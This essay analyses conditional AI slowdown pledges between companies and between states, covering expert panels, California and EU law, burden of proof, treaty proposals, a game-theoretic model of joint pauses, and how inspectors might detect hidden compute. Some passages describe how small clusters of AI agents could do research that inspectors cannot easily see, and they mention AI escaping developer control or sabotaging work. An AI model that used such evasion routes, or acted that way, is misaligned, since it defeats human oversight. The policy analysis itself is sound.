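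Even a well-placed evaluator needs a clear claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposals for regulation, which specified some parts, such as overriding state laws, far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that everything else depended on. A numerical trigger reduces this problem, though the evaluator still has to know how to calculate the number. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses repeatable tests for evaluators as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let a second evaluator check the first one's result.

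### A panel written into a contract

The AI industry has already tried giving such a decision to experts. Under their earlier agreements, OpenAI's board alone would decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that decision would cut off some of Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. These were the main terms that depended on the panel, and one that did not:

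- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel found.

The companies' public summary left out who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, how they would recognize AGI and how long they could take. A slowdown pledge would most need to copy these details.

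By July 2026 the companies had revised their partnership again, and Microsoft had given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). OpenAI's payments apparently now run through 2030 regardless of how its technology develops. That would leave the panel with little to decide, and it isn't clear that the clause still stands.

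The panel for ruling on OpenAI's AGI declaration shows that large companies will agree to let outsiders rule on a vague technical milestone worth billions of dollars. But that panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, which OpenAI had a financial reason to do. A company facing a pause would have reason to stay silent, so a slowdown pledge would have to let an evaluator or the panel itself start the process.

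The other change would keep the parties from cancelling the deal by mutual agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the panel's answer, so each had a reason to bring evidence. Once fixed dates suited them both, they could rewrite the contract. Two AI companies that had promised each other to slow down could do the same when they both wanted to race. To prevent this, the contract could give an outsider, such as a trustee holding their deposits, the right to enforce it and refuse any change.

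### Penalties for ignoring a published threshold

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state's Attorney General can sue for fines if a company ignores its own threshold. The fines are tiny for companies of this size.

California can enforce a threshold under SB 53 only if it is in the framework that the company publishes under that law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as involving weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by AI without meaningful human oversight, or AI that escapes its developer's control. Faster AI research isn't on the list, so a company can apparently leave a research threshold out of its framework. Anthropic's main policy is separate from its legal framework, so the state probably couldn't enforce the research threshold in that policy.

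The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might include statements about a voluntary pledge. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that told the public its speed-up was below two could probably rely on that exception if its best estimate was 1.97.

Only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, so an evaluator or a rival can do no more than complain. The law protects employees who work on safety risks and report serious dangers, but probably not embedded evaluators, who work for somebody else. A pledge that relies on embedded evaluators should include its own protection for them.

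The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an early allegation under the law in February 2026. It accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and it didn't think this model could. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

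OpenAI may have been right about what its rule meant, but it wrote the rule, applied it and then explained it, and outsiders had no quick way to get a ruling. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often choose the interpretation that goes against the insurer that wrote it. A pledge could adopt the same principle, which would give companies a strong reason to write clearly.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it is close to California's law and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. That office could in time become something like a bank supervisor for AI companies, though the law doesn't give it the power to order a slowdown.

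The European Union has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. A panel of independent scientists, the closest thing yet to a standing expert panel with government backing, can alert the Commission to a danger, but the Commission decides whether to act.

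The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and those that fail to do so can be fined up to 3% of turnover. It doesn't directly punish a company for crossing its own threshold. But companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to follow a safety framework with defined levels of risk, so ignoring a level would be good evidence against them. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research and never sells in Europe.

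Amodei's November plan would let the American government block training as well as releases, under a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments, because so little is known about how to measure these risks. He would still rather have a government make those judgments than a company that weighs the public's risks against its own benefits. An agency would also need evaluators inside the companies, because its rulings would depend on the quality of its evidence.

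### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the burden of proof can decide the case. Suppose a pledge takes effect when progress reaches twice its earlier speed, and the evidence is as uncertain as METR's was for Anthropic, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The evaluator couldn't prove that the company had reached that speed, and the company couldn't prove that it hadn't, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose.

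The company holds the logs and can run further experiments, so it makes sense to give it most of the burden of proof. The old version of Anthropic's policy did something like this by requiring the company to make a positive case for safety at the policy's lower research threshold. But a company can't easily prove that AI is *not* responsible for faster progress, and if the rule sets a standard it can never meet, anyone could start a pause by asking for one.

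A compromise is to split the burden of proof. The evaluator might have to show that progress is probably at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The company would then have to show that it is less than twice as fast. The company could keep its most sensitive secrets, but if it withheld relevant data, the judge could assume that the data would have counted against it, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys or withholds evidence.

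### Whether the judge may act on forecasts

A judge who can consider only measured progress will often rule after the dangerous period has begun. Anthropic's threshold addresses this by also counting a doubling that the company expects, and the company based its November finding on such an expectation. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an outside evaluator with access to the loss curve could also warn of a jump early.

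The EU's code of practice already calls for companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. American courts also act on predictions. To get an urgent order, a party must show that irreparable harm is likely without it, not merely possible, as the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008).

Forecasts are easy to skew, though. A company that wants to continue can predict that progress will level off, while a worried evaluator can extrapolate from the period of fastest progress. The pledge should therefore specify the forecasting method in advance and limit how far ahead forecasts can extend, perhaps to the next model or the next six months. If the forecast proves wrong, the slowdown should end without the company having to prove anything else.

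### A dispute that lasts 60 days

Suppose a company has promised to stop training stronger models once progress reaches twice its earlier speed. An evaluator finds that progress has reached that speed. The company objects, and a panel takes 60 days to rule. Assume at first that the evaluator is right.

If the slowdown is in force during the dispute, the company makes little progress before the ruling, except through research that doesn't need new training runs. If it isn't in force, the company makes 120 days of progress at its earlier speed. At the ninefold gain per normal year in Anthropic's example, that is about a 2.1-fold gain (9^(120/365)). A third option is to hold the company to its earlier speed until the panel rules.

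| Rule during the 60 days | Progress, in days at the earlier speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops | Close to 0 | Little |
| Earlier speed only | 60 | 1.4-fold |
| No slowdown | 120 | 2.1-fold |

The speed of progress is also in dispute. Under METR's range, 60 days without a slowdown would bring between 78 and 180 days' worth of progress. Waiting for a ruling therefore does the most damage when progress is fastest, which is also when the evaluator is most clearly right.

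If the evaluator is wrong and the slowdown is in force, the company has stopped for 60 days unnecessarily, and a rival that was three months behind is now only one month behind. Without the slowdown, the company would have lost only what it spent on the dispute.

The better rule depends on how likely it is that the trigger has been met and how harmful each mistake would be. If wrongly continuing is *k* times as harmful as wrongly stopping, the slowdown should apply when the probability that the trigger has been met is above 1/(1 + *k*). Someone who thinks wrongly continuing is four times as harmful should want the company to stop if that probability is above 1 in 5. When the best estimate is almost exactly at the trigger's threshold, as it was for Anthropic, the probability is around a half, so the company should stop unless a needless delay would be the worse mistake.

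The interim rule also affects companies' incentives. A company that can keep training during a dispute has a reason to prolong it, since each extra day brings two days' worth of progress. If the company has to stop, its rivals have a reason to start disputes. A new 60-day dispute every 90 days would halt its training two-thirds of the time. The pledge should therefore let only named evaluators start a dispute, and require new evidence before they reopen one.

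Both mistakes do less damage if the judge rules faster. British construction law offers a model. Either side of a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. If the two sides can't agree on an adjudicator, a professional body can choose one. Both must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling. With a 28-day limit, the company in the example would make 56 days' worth of progress before a ruling instead of 120.

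A milder interim rule would let the company continue but bar it from using its newest model for capabilities research until the ruling. Researchers would use the previous model instead, as in the waiting period that Gould and Bostock modeled. If the company is right that AI has sped up its research only a little, it should lose little by doing without the new model for 60 days. It would lose much more if AI were speeding up its research a lot, but then the evaluator would probably be right.

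## Conditional slowdowns between states

A 28-day adjudication works in construction disputes because a court will enforce the result, but no court could enforce one against the United States or China. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority, and either country could veto a penalty in the UN Security Council. A state can also withdraw from a treaty, as the United States did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after six months' notice.

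The main penalty for breaking a slowdown between states is that the other side starts racing again. This deters cheating only if the other side finds out in time, and governments can hide research better than companies can, because they can build secret facilities and imprison staff who talk about them. Each government has to worry that the other has a hidden program, even if neither does. But a government can force every company on its territory to slow down, and it has satellites and spies to watch its rivals.

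### A treaty with a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024). The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders "once we get too close to loss of control". Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. A lab could still develop general-purpose AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, or once in 50,000 years. Nobody can measure the risk from an AI model that precisely, so a regulator who applied this limit strictly would have to stop nearly all frontier training.

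A fuller version came from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It has two steps:

1. If a model takes more than a set amount of computing power to train, the institutes test it at intervals during development, and auditors check the developer's security and management.
2. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer works must make it pause.

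The institutes would set the computing threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals that put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Their provisions include no explicit condition for letting a developer resume, though presumably it could do so once it had convinced the institutes. They also have no separate trigger for research automation, so automation would matter only if an institute thought it made losing control more likely.

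The biggest difficulty is deciding whose institute's test results to trust. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results, so China would rely on an American agency to say that American models were safe, and vice versa. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, only five organizations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each state would still be responsible for pausing its own developers.

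### A halt with a release condition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is MIRI's proposal to limit AI training before a dangerous model appears, because MIRI thinks the world should stop well before the danger. The limits would apply as soon as the agreement is fully in force, though governments could build up to that in stages. The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Its condition is for ending the halt, which would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. That might take decades.

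The upper limit is strict enough that a developer could not train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, because that automation might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training every year, so their proposed agreement also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. It bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify too, which would presumably include ways to train large models on many small, scattered clusters of chips.

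The plan would give up the American lead and many useful abilities, and it would outlaw some kinds of computer science. Its creators admit that there is no political will for it.

### How long a leader can pause alone

The United States could pause first and hope that China follows. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in about six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates 12 months, although both start from a lead of roughly the same size.

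The paper models two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The leader's *raw lead* is how long ago it was at the follower's current level. Gan sets this at six months. The *catch-up time* is how long the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up.

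The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.9, a raw lead of six months gives a catch-up time of about 12 months. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

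The 12-month catch-up time therefore depends on how much the follower copies. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan took the six-month lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent.

A pause also gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. This table shows the chance, in the model, that either country's AI causes a catastrophe, under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

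| | Danger ends when the first country reaches 1 | Each country's danger lasts until it reaches 1 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first assumption makes pausing look very good, even for a country that pauses alone. It requires the winner to end the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. If the winner doesn't do this, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the follower does less safety research and still has to get through the dangerous period.

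In the model, a leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it spends at least 0.86% of its computing power on capabilities research, down from 50% at full speed. The follower can't overtake once it has nothing left to copy, because its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of ability. But the leader's margin shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves it no time to react to a surprise.

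In the model, waiting periods in only one country can make catastrophe more likely. Gan tests a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, much like a waiting period. With no foreign rival, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing, it raises the chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, and the follower draws close just when AI is most dangerous. A monthly ceiling on risk instead raises the chance to 97%. These increases again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Under the other assumption, the waiting rule lowers the chance slightly, from 99% to 97%.

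### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the pause could in principle last for years. But both keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity rises with its square root, so it doubles every year. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause has four times the research capacity it had at the start, so it needs less time to catch up with the paused leader.

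Gan combines this with a game like the one between two companies, but with inspectors. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, cheating has an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*. Keeping the agreement yields 2.5, so cheating is no better once *p* reaches about 32%. "In time" means within the *response window*, which is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating faster to keep that 32% chance.

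Faster inspection costs more, and each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is what it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. At the cost Gan assumes, spending that much buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to find a continuing breach. The table converts the paper's detection rates into average times and assumes that the leader can restart at once.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Slowest average detection that still deters cheating (months) | Would both countries pay for it? |
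|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 26.8 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15.0 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, from 2035 to 2040.

The weak inspections in this example make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would cost each country about three and a half times what it gains from the agreement, even at the start of the pause. A government that fears losing everything to a hidden program probably wouldn't accept a 68% chance that one would succeed if tried, even if trying would be irrational for the other side.

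The pause could last longer if both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verified it. In the simulation, this commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, which lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Keeping the agreement then becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the pause can last 25.5 months.

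### Which assumptions drive the dates

Other changes to the example move the date at least as much:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never holds |
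| The leader's own chance to cheat also grows with its computing power | 12.4 |

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the governments place on winning and surviving. The results depend heavily on these values. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk in the simulation is 80%. At that risk, a country that caught the other cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly. With the simulation's risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

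The example also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from cheating than the game suggests.

So the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. If the two countries agreed to stop adding chips for AI research, the time to respond would stay constant.

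Inspectors could also lengthen the window. Gan assumes that the follower can secretly run its whole research program, which would be hard if inspectors were watching most of its chips. If it could use only a tenth of its computing power, its own research would be about 3.2 times slower (√10), and its catch-up time in the constant-speed version of the model would rise from 12 months to about 19.5.

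### What inspectors can see

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity, give off heat that satellites can detect, and contain thousands of specialized chips from very few manufacturers. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking on them. Customs and financial records are the most practical, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then on-site inspections. Chips that report their own location or workload come last, because the technology needs more research and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

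The MIRI agreement would use all of these. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster is almost useless for a big training run.

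A group of 16 chips could be much more useful for research by AI agents. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, the group produces about 1.4 billion a day. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day, so this equals the work of almost 2,800 people if the agents are as good as people. The agents would have hardly any computing power left for experiments, which limits what they could discover. But they could develop a better training method that fits on a memory stick and is ready to use as soon as the country restarts training.

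Agents are also hard to spot inside a monitored facility. Inspectors would first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and an AI agent doing research is an existing model being run. Inspectors would have to see what the agent was writing to tell it apart from a customer's coding assistant, and no government would readily show a rival that. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much. Gan leaves this drawback of inspections out of the game.

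Scher and colleagues would enforce the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This could work while research needs hundreds of people, but automation reduces the number who know about it. Biological weapons, which scientists can also develop in ordinary-looking laboratories, are a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them.

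A treaty on research automation would therefore work better if it limited things inspectors can count, such as chips and large training runs, even though these are only rough proxies for the research itself.

### The dispute over sanctions on Iran

States have already disputed whether one of them had properly activated a trigger. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and the UN lifted its sanctions on Iran. If a participant in the deal told the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only block the vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so it couldn't stop them from returning.

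The United States tried to use this rule to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Most of the Security Council replied that it was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return. Britain, France and Germany invoked the rule on August 28, 2025, when Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Iran, Russia and China did not seriously dispute the amount. They argued that the Europeans had no right to use the rule because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes.

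The Council voted on September 19, and only four of its 15 members supported keeping the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on September 28, but Iran, Russia and China called their return legally void, and Russia said it would not enforce them.

The design was clever because it made the penalty the default and set a deadline. A pledge on AI could use the same design, with a slowdown starting 30 days after a formal notice unless both sides agree that the notice was mistaken. It should also specify whether a country that has broken the agreement may still give notice, which the parties to the earlier agreement argued about in 2025.

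Two other problems are harder to fix through better drafting. The penalty came six years after Iran first exceeded the limits in 2019, while the response windows in Gan's model last months. The penalty's strength also depended on which states were willing to apply it. If the United States and China disagreed about whether a trigger had been met, no group of larger powers could impose an answer on either.

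### Where the United States and China stand

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

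The US and Chinese governments use different names for AI in their official statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a plan to talk, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

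By November 11 the dialogue had begun, but the governments were still setting up the incident channel, according to remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the phrase creates no commitments until the governments define it.

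The most specific promise is about military decisions that use AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise has no triggering condition and would be very hard to verify.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly promised to slow AI development if some condition is met. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they still disagree about AI chips and export controls. The United States tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain relations. In Gan's model, such controls could make a pause easier to sustain. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens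 its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. But China would have to sign an agreement whose terms depended on keeping it behind.

The governments could use the incident channel for a first, modest conditional pledge. Each could promise to tell the other within a week if one of its companies reported that AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. Neither would have to slow down or admit inspectors, so they would give up little by agreeing. A government could easily break the promise in secret, unless the company had already announced the finding publicly, as Anthropic did in November. However, the governments have described the channel as being for serious incidents, and a gradual speed-up in research might not count as one.
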